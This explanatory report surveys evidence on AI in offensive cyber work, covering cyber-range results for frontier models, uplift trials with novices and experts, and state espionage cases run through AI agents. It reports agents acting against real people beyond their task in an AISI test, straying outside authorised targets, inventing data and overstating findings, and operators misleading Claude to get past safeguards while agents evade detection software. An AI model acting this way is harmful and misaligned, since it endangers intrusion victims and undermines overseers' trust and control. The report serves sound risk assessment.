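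A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the company network could be luck. The industrial result is harder to attribute to luck, because every other model had failed all of its attempts at that system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the parts of the industrial system made up of ordinary computers, so its attempts didn't test its ability with industrial equipment.

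Complete attacks can become common quite suddenly. Suppose that a model had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and could not retry. It would need about a 96% chance at each step to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents do retry, so these percentages don't describe any actual model, but they suggest why a modest gain in reliability can be enough for an agent to work without human help.

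### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Mythos Preview was known mostly for its ability to break software, which some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gathers the public evidence and separates finding a flaw, such as a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, from writing an exploit for it. An attack on unknown flaws needs both abilities.

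Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, including AISI's, into one index of the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The released version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests. Some commentators had called the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

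The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credit for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries, though recognising a flaw is probably easier once somebody else has found it.

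Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than those tools had. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. It can often test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saves people from having to check.

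Models that get better at exploiting flaws may matter for espionage even if they don't get better at finding them. Software makers publish information about flaws when they fix them, and many users install the fixes late, so an attacker who can turn a published flaw into a working exploit has less need to discover a new one. Several tests in Epoch AI's index resemble this situation because they give the model a description of the flaw and ask it for the exploit.

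### Tests of the newest models

The Decoder reported that by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the 32-step network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, did considerably better than Sol in tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the third set consists of short exercises that each test a single skill.

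| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

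On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult.

GPT-6 Astra also found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it and read its data. The model also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found how an app with permission to read text messages could also alter or delete them. A spy would still have needed to get such an app onto the device. Irregular saw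 no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a harder range that simulates a company with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%, which would still be very high for an attack of this kind.

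Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building the test network, or cyber range, and expected it to last much longer. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and made tools as they needed them, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

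The models had some advantages that an ordinary customer or a real intruder would lack. AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup mistake also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately.

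AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, partly because the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. But Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of defenses. Zero Energy followed many good practices and had undergone an expert review, but it was a new network that no attacker had tested. Irregular's hardest challenges involve real products, some of which have presumably survived years of attacks.

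AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for models from companies other than OpenAI, so readers can't use the range to tell whether Anthropic's or Google's newest models match OpenAI's.

### Defenders, time and intelligence

None of AISI's ranges had a security team trying to stop the attack. The two older ones also lacked defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody watched the alerts or shut down suspicious accounts. On a staffed network, defenders would have a reasonable chance of noticing something during 15 hours of activity. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which includes a new test with Claude Code, also calls for exercises with active defenders.

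Irregular's figures suggest that this omission matters. GPT-6 Astra improved at nearly everything except avoiding detection, where its score stayed at about half. A model could therefore become much better at reaching secret files without becoming much better at doing so unnoticed. But this is only one set of short exercises, and half is already enough for an attacker who can tolerate being caught on some targets. Many small organisations, including activist groups and local newspapers, have no security team to detect an intrusion.

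Those targets differ from the test networks in other ways. Zero Energy had no cloud services or real users, and AISI kept the models off the internet, so they could not look up an employee or trick anyone into giving away a password. The spies who targeted Tibetan activists got into accounts through that kind of trick. Testing these abilities is risky. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a test, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and tightened control of internet access before resuming most of them.

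The tests are also short. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, while the British operation against Belgacom ran in stages over 2010 and 2011. Over months, a company replaces computers, changes passwords and updates its software, and any of these can cut off an intruder. A spying program may also have to stay quiet for weeks and then still work. Success in such short tests is weak evidence that a model could keep its access for months, and repeated break-ins would be a poor substitute if each one risked alerting the victim.

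In all of these ranges, the testers chose the target and the goal. A spy has to decide whose mailbox is worth entering, which of perhaps 50,000 messages matter, and whether they are true. Language models can translate and summarise, so they may well help with this work, but AISI's ranges don't measure it. An agent that took over a ministry's network and copied only files with no intelligence value would have passed the technical part of the test.

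## Trials of unskilled people working with AI

In AISI's ranges, specialists set the goal and then let the model run. A person with little training working with a model has to decide what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and keep going after a failure. AISI commissioned a trial from RAND to find out how such people do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial.

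### RAND's randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. RAND randomly assigned half to groups with AI and half to control groups without it. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more interested in programming, and random assignment keeps such differences from being mistaken for an effect of the AI.

Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains. Each chain was a series of questions that led through a complete attack on a practice system. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. The AI groups used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These groups used the models as plain chatbots, with no agent to run commands for them.

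RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers and mainly compared novices with "technical" participants. Some technical participants had cybersecurity backgrounds, but the trial focused on people below the level of expert attackers.

Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

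Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and did less to improve their work at every later step. In SaferAI's formula, such help would mostly add actors and attempts. Someone who would have given up after ten minutes may keep trying all day, so RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, so novices might have gained more without safeguards.

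### What an insignificant result means

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a difference doesn't meet this threshold, there may be no real difference, or the trial may have been too small to confirm one.

A hypothetical trial with the same 18-point gain shows how much sample size matters. Suppose 15 of 50 novices (30%) finish a chain without AI and 24 of 50 (48%) finish it with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −1 to +37 points, so AI might not help at all or might more than double the number of people who finish. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true gain is 18 points, researchers would need about 110 novices in each group, or 220 in total. RAND had 157 participants across all its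 skill tiers.

It is harder still to show that novices gain more than technical people, because that comparison is subject to the errors in both estimates. If the invented trial also had 50 technical participants in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 60% to 65%, the interval for the 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would run from about −14 to +40 points.

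Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder chains, so imprecision was not the problem there. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the true success rate for such people is very probably below 4%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable unskilled people to carry out difficult attacks in eight hours, but poor evidence of how much the chatbots helped with easy ones.

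The speed figures include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slow beginners finish who would otherwise have failed, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate how much AI sped up any one person. Because few people finished, one or two unusually quick people could also have changed the result considerably.

### The same challenges with an agent

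In June 2026, RAND published a re-test of the challenges that replaced the participants with an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to get around unresponsive processes. Both models were publicly available, unlike Claude Mythos Preview.

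RAND's own researchers did the re-test, with no novices and no new control group, so it was not a second randomised trial. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions and could presumably tell whether a program was stuck or just slow. The re-test also changed both the model and the tool, so it can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of letting the model run its own commands.

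The control group's results from RAND's trial are still useful, because people without AI have probably not become much better at hacking since 2025. Nearly everyone in that group failed the harder chains, which an AI agent can now finish if somebody starts it and keeps it running. The uplift for novices on those chains should therefore be close to the share of novices who can do this. If half of them can, the uplift would be about 50 percentage points, which a trial of RAND's size would easily detect. A new randomised trial would mainly measure how many people can install the agent, deal with any refusals, and leave it alone while it works. RAND thinks some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting, but expects this to matter less over time, partly because a chatbot can explain it.

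RAND also considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many systems without up-to-date fixes "very soon, if not now". Unskilled attackers who run other people's programs, known as script kiddies, used to need a skilled programmer to have written one for the flaw they wanted to exploit. Claude Code can write and run such a program on request.

RAND observed that a model found the progress another model had already made on a target and used it to save time and money. Such leftover work can make an agent look more capable than it is, which is a reason for some caution about agent tests generally. But a company that cleans up badly after a break-in leaves the same kind of shortcut for the next intruder.

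### Novices with code written by a model

RAND's two studies leave open whether AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones. AI levels skills if it narrows the gap between them and multiplies skills if it widens the gap. If a beginner can solve 10 challenges and an expert 50, an AI that doubles everyone's results widens the gap from 40 to 80, and defenders face experts who are more dangerous. An AI that adds 20 for the beginner and 5 for the expert narrows the gap to 25, and defenders face more people who can do moderate damage. RAND's estimates of 18 and 5 points are weak evidence of levelling.

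In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices a choice of eight attack tasks that such people might realistically try. Experts had checked each task step by step. The novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

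In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a randomly chosen person with code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval, from 46% to 72%, includes 50%, so this result was not significant. The two analyses don't really conflict, because the first draws on 101 attempts and the second on only eight tasks. The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If each group were equally likely to do better on each task, the group with code would do better on seven or more about 3.5% of the time.

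Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. The code seems to have narrowed the skill gap, but some of the narrowing could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one task partly through bad luck tend to do better on another, with or without help. An extra step is also far less than a finished attack, and the modest gain fits RAND's finding that chatbots helped novices mostly at the beginning.

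### Reverse engineering

The clearest evidence of levelling comes from software reverse engineering, working out what a finished program does without its source code. Defenders do this to understand malicious software, and attackers do it to look for flaws. For *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, mainly through personal and professional connections. Each participant analysed two small programs, one with an AI assistant and one without, and explained in writing how to get at the secret each program protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

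The main measure was score per minute. Novices' rate rose by 98% with AI, to a level not significantly different from the experts'. The experts' rate hardly changed, because they got through standard algorithms much faster with AI but spent longer on code written specially for the programs.

Again, the lack of a significant difference between novices and experts does not show that they performed equally well. Of the ten best performers with AI, five were novices and five were experts, but nine of the ten worst were novices. AI seems to have helped some novices reach the top, while others stayed at the bottom.

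They were also not beginners in RAND's sense. The novices had an average of two years' experience of reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts, and Basque and colleagues had looked for people who had already used AI for this work. A complete beginner might not recognise a useful summary, let alone a false one. Despite their training, three participants reported a nonexistent flaw because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Participants who asked the AI to look for vulnerabilities more often tended to understand the program less well.

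A summary by EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works, compares the experts' result with a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which early-2025 AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. In both cases, checking and correcting the AI's answers used up time the AI had saved elsewhere. But the models in the reverse-engineering study were already old when the study appeared. Most participants chose versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. The assistant summarised or renamed parts of the program when someone clicked on them, but it couldn't investigate the program alone.

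Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to nine models working as agents. For each model, they tested whether they could rule out a score more than one point lower, on a seven-point scale, than that of the ten best human analysts. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both programs. These models took about 11 minutes on each, while the ten best humans had taken 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

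The other six models did less well, and the newer models may have been trained on the programs, which the earlier team had made public. The programs were also small. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that many of the larger ones would not fit in full into even the largest model's working memory. Still, the results followed a similar sequence to RAND's. An assistant helped the less experienced people but did little for experts, and about a year later an agent did the whole task without either group.

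### Competition teams

Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, drew a conclusion more favourable to experts. In November 2025 it held a three-day competition with 36 challenges, open to human-only teams and to teams that directed AI agents. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published by Hack The Box, compares 120 AI teams with 958 human-only teams. The headline of a news report by Mitchell (2026) sums up the company's reading: *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*.

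The data support that reading for speed but not for the number of challenges solved.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI teams' advantage over human-only teams in solving challenges was smaller among stronger teams, which is consistent with AI levelling skills. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. But the AI teams' advantage in speed was larger among stronger teams, which suggests that AI multiplies existing skill. Mitchell reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

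This pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because a team that already solves most of the challenges has little room to solve more but can still solve them sooner. The averaging method also matters. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and human-only teams 50%, and they solve a second challenge 5% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is 1.27 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

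The most serious problem is selection. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and a team able to connect an agent to the competition in 2025 probably knew a good deal already. Many human-only teams can't have tried very hard, because as a group they solved only 19% of the "very easy" challenges. The top 5% consists of six of the 120 AI teams and 48 of the 958 human-only teams. Nobody knows how those six AI teams would have done without AI, so the 312% figure doesn't measure what AI added to their skill. The company also sells the training that its report recommends.

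According to Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, three teams solved every challenge in the company's 2025 competition for businesses, and 15 did so in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed between the years, so the increase is suggestive at most.

### Task, tool and participants

The studies measured different things, so together they don't settle whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger participants. When the AI advised or supplied code, weaker participants usually gained more in what they completed or understood. RAND, Che and colleagues, and Basque and colleagues all found signs of this, though only Basque and colleagues both compared novices with experts and found a significant gain for novices. Stronger participants had less room to improve in what they completed, but they sometimes saved time.

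AI tools also differ in how much skill they take to use. In the reverse-engineering study, people who had often used AI for such work did no better with it than people who hadn't. They mostly pressed buttons that sent prompts written by the researchers, so skill in using AI could make little difference. Competitors who bring and direct their own AI need more of that skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which 64% of people who reported little security expertise but much AI expertise reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who reported little of either, 85% completed one challenge or none. Knowing how to work with AI may therefore partly replace knowing how to hack, although people who call themselves AI experts are probably good with computers in general. This suggests that the novices who benefit most are people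 with related technical skills, such as web developers with no hacking experience.

The nature of the task may matter more than the tool. In RAND's challenges and the competitions, participants know what to look for and get confirmation when they have found it. A spy inside an unfamiliar network gets no such confirmation. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation with an open-ended penetration test, in which participants had to choose their own directions and judge whether a result was worth reporting. The study matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and everyone had eight hours.

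The people with AI reported more valid findings across more machines, and more of these people got results inside the internal network, which outsiders could not reach directly. But the highest individual score came from someone without AI. This is again consistent with levelling, although one person's score is weak evidence. People with AI also tended to follow similar routes, presumably because they all took suggestions from the same model.

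The same agent, running alone with the same time budget, did not get into any internal machines. This was one run with one model on a harder kind of task, and the most capable models might have done better, so the apparent conflict with RAND's re-test may not be real. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 interventions by the 20 people with AI, or about seven an hour each, whereas RAND's researchers needed to do almost nothing. Some of these interventions only approved a proposed action, but others corrected errors or pointed the agent somewhere new, which takes some idea of where to point it.

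Reports from users in 2026 are similarly divided. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that organisations testing the strongest models on real systems found that the models may still need considerable expertise to work well. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, however, concludes from the company's banned accounts that attackers no longer need the highest technical skill to work across all stages of an attack. Both can be true if an unskilled attacker can now attempt every stage but an expert still gets better results from the same model.

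For espionage, skill probably matters most in deciding what to leave alone. In the open-ended test, people with AI strayed outside the authorised targets much more often than people without it, even though a human was supervising. A spy has no authorised scope, but every unnecessary scan of another machine gives defenders another chance to notice. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes something similar in its 2026 competition, where some participants' agents submitted large numbers of wrong answers, faster than a person could. That may get a competitor disqualified, but similar behaviour on a ministry's network could end the operation, and a novice may not realise how conspicuous the agent is.

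## State espionage groups that used AI

Intelligence services would not take part in randomised trials, so public evidence about their use of AI comes from companies that sell models, which can see their customers' requests, and from security companies that investigate intrusions. Each sees only part of an operation, and both have commercial reasons to publish striking cases.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that a group was running largely through Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, including some at large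 technology companies and government agencies.

Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each intrusion among several copies of Claude. They also had to mislead the model about the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by likely intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

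Anthropic estimates, from the pattern and pace of activity, that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Activity peaked at several operations per second, far more than a person could manage. The percentage depends on how the work is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude 1–4 hours and the operator 2–10 minutes. In another, emptying a database took Claude 2–6 hours and the operator 5–20 minutes. By time, people did 1–14% of the work in these examples. Their share would be much smaller if measured by the number of commands, and much larger if measured by the importance of the decisions. Neither example includes the time the group spent building its scaffolding.

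Claude also made errors that hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A professional intelligence service can probably check such results better than a beginner.

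Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified authorities and affected organisations. There are signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams for longer operations. If so, banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called the report "made up". Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it a "marketing stunt".

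The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an intrusion, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Investigators usually publish them, and as University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, they let other victims recognise the same intruder. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *backlash over anthropic ai cyberattack paper mounts*, summed up the result as "90% Flex 10% Value". The group mostly used common open-source tools, whose traces would have looked much like those of an authorised security test, but the addresses of its servers would probably still have helped.

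Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it traced the group to China. It told CyberScoop it had further evidence it could not disclose. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Other critics saw nothing new in the operation. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary but argued that having an AI run them with so little human involvement was new. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. That precedent makes the GTG-1002 operation less original, but it also makes Anthropic's account more plausible.

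The DeepLearning.AI article also argued that a few successes among dozens of targets undercut Anthropic's claim of a dangerous new capability. The strength of that argument depends on the baseline. If the handful was four, the success rate was 13%, about twice what SaferAI's researchers estimated for ransomware attempts on smaller companies without AI. The two figures measure different things, so this comparison doesn't prove much. The low rate doesn't prove much on its own either, because an attempt that takes an operator ten minutes can fail often and still be worth making.

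Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that several researchers also doubted that the models of 2025 could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not think attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

This last objection is now less convincing. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack, and the agent in RAND's re-test needed almost no human help. These tests do not, however, show what an older model did for GTG-1002.

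The other objections remain unresolved. MITRE has added the operation to ATT&CK, but it describes the group only as having a "likely China nexus". Its entries on individual techniques all cite the same source, so the listing is not independent confirmation. Anthropic remains the only source for the 80–90% estimate and the link to the Chinese state.

### Vapor Panda

The security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of AI agents carrying out an espionage operation in October 2026, a kind of evidence that outsiders lacked in the case of GTG-1002. The transcripts came from a server that was sometimes open to the internet. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the operation to a group with links to China. From 17 October, the group spent 11 days attacking more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included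 foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group used ARTEX, scaffolding made for penetration testing, mostly with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a human operator set the goals and intervened at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The operator also supplied material from earlier leaks. For example, the agents got into a Greek government body's mailboxes with keys that the organisation had apparently never replaced. The keys came from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which a newcomer with the same agents would not have had.

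CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active after breaking in at nine organisations. It told Kapko (*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, 2026) that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. The number of successful intrusions is therefore at least nine and possibly about 140, and headlines used the higher figure. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the published accounts cite no confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike itself reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

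The agents mainly made the group faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who saw no new techniques, told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of an agent's commands go to approaches that fail, so a higher command rate does not bring a proportional rise in success. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the largest budget in AISI's comparison of models on the 32-step network.

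CrowdStrike found this group working much as Anthropic had described GTG-1002, but with a different company's model, which makes Anthropic's account considerably more credible. The method also seems to be spreading. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in the first part of October, although some of the increase may reflect analysts getting better at recognising them.

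Kaspersky, another security company, described a similar operation against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in manually, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they introduced an AI agent, they had control of the administrators' accounts within three to four days. They left Chinese comments in their scripts and worked roughly Chinese office hours, but Kaspersky did not link them to a known group, and it is unclear whether they worked for a state.

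### GTG-20006

Anthropic disclosed a Russian case in September 2026. According to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments, and on diplomats and defence companies. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets fit Russian interests. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This wording is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002.

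The company found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, so not all of them were victims. The confirmed thefts include mail from at least eight organisations, mailboxes exported from at least two makers of drone parts, and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days working out how that system was built, including its suppliers and an unannounced product. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

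The group used Claude at every stage to research targets, help build the tools and servers behind deceptive emails, carry out parts of the intrusions, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People directed the intrusions and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. The group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Mythos models.

Outsiders can check this case better than the earlier one. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and in July Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, which involved companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. This supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions, though not necessarily of how much of the work AI did.

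### Rebuilt malware and the cost to defenders

GTG-20006 also automated the job of modifying malware to avoid detection, which used to keep its developers busy. When a security product recognised one of the group's programs, AI agents altered and rebuilt it, and they were set up to continue until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but elsewhere it limits the claim to defences that rely on static detection alone, and says that capable attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory".

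Static detection uses signatures, which are fixed features of a known malicious program, such as a stretch of its code. Checking for a signature takes few resources and rarely raises a false alarm, but the signature may stop working when the program changes. Signatures used to make more work for attackers because a person had to rewrite the program.

Suppose a group's developer needs five days to rebuild a program, and security products take ten days to recognise each new version. The group then has a usable program for 10 days out of every 15, or 67% of the time. If an AI agent rebuilds it in an hour, the group has one almost all the time, about half as much again. The gain is much larger against faster defenders. If they recognise each version after one day, the group has a usable program about 17% of the time with the human developer and 96% with the agent. Automatic rebuilding therefore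 most weakens the signature-based defences that used to work best, though signatures can still find old copies on victims' computers.

Behavioural detection monitors what a program or an account does. It might flag an unfamiliar program that reads saved passwords, or an account that suddenly copies ten thousand messages. A rebuilt program can look like a new file but behave as before. Developers can make an espionage tool slower or quieter, but to be useful it still has to collect information and send it somewhere.

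Behavioural detection takes more work, however, because it raises more false alarms that someone has to investigate. Backup software, for example, also copies large numbers of files. Anthropic's claim seems right to the extent that automatic rebuilding pushes defenders towards this more laborious method, which is hard on small organisations without a security team.

Some evidence suggests that behavioural detection still hinders attackers who use AI. Vapor Panda's operators told their agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The agents deliberately avoided machines with such protection, according to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). They would have had little reason to do so if they could easily get past it. CrowdStrike sells the software, so it benefits from this finding, but the avoidance also shows that the software does not protect machines without it. An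 agent's speed can also expose it, because no employee enters 1,500 commands an hour.

However, GTG-20006 relied only partly on malicious programs. It got much of its access by taking over cloud email accounts, which may leave no program on the victim's computer to detect. Anthropic doesn't say how long the rebuilt programs survived on victims' networks, so it is unclear how much the automation helped the group.

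### Google's threat reports

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) regularly reports on how attackers use AI, based on its investigations of intrusions and on misuse of Google's Gemini model. Its reports from November 2025 to November 2026 cover the period in which all these operations became known.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that changes its behaviour while running. These programs get some of their instructions from an AI model after reaching the victim's computer, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Google saw the Russian group Fancy Bear use one such program against Ukraine, the first time it had seen one in a live operation. Another was experimental, with no demonstrated ability to break into anything.

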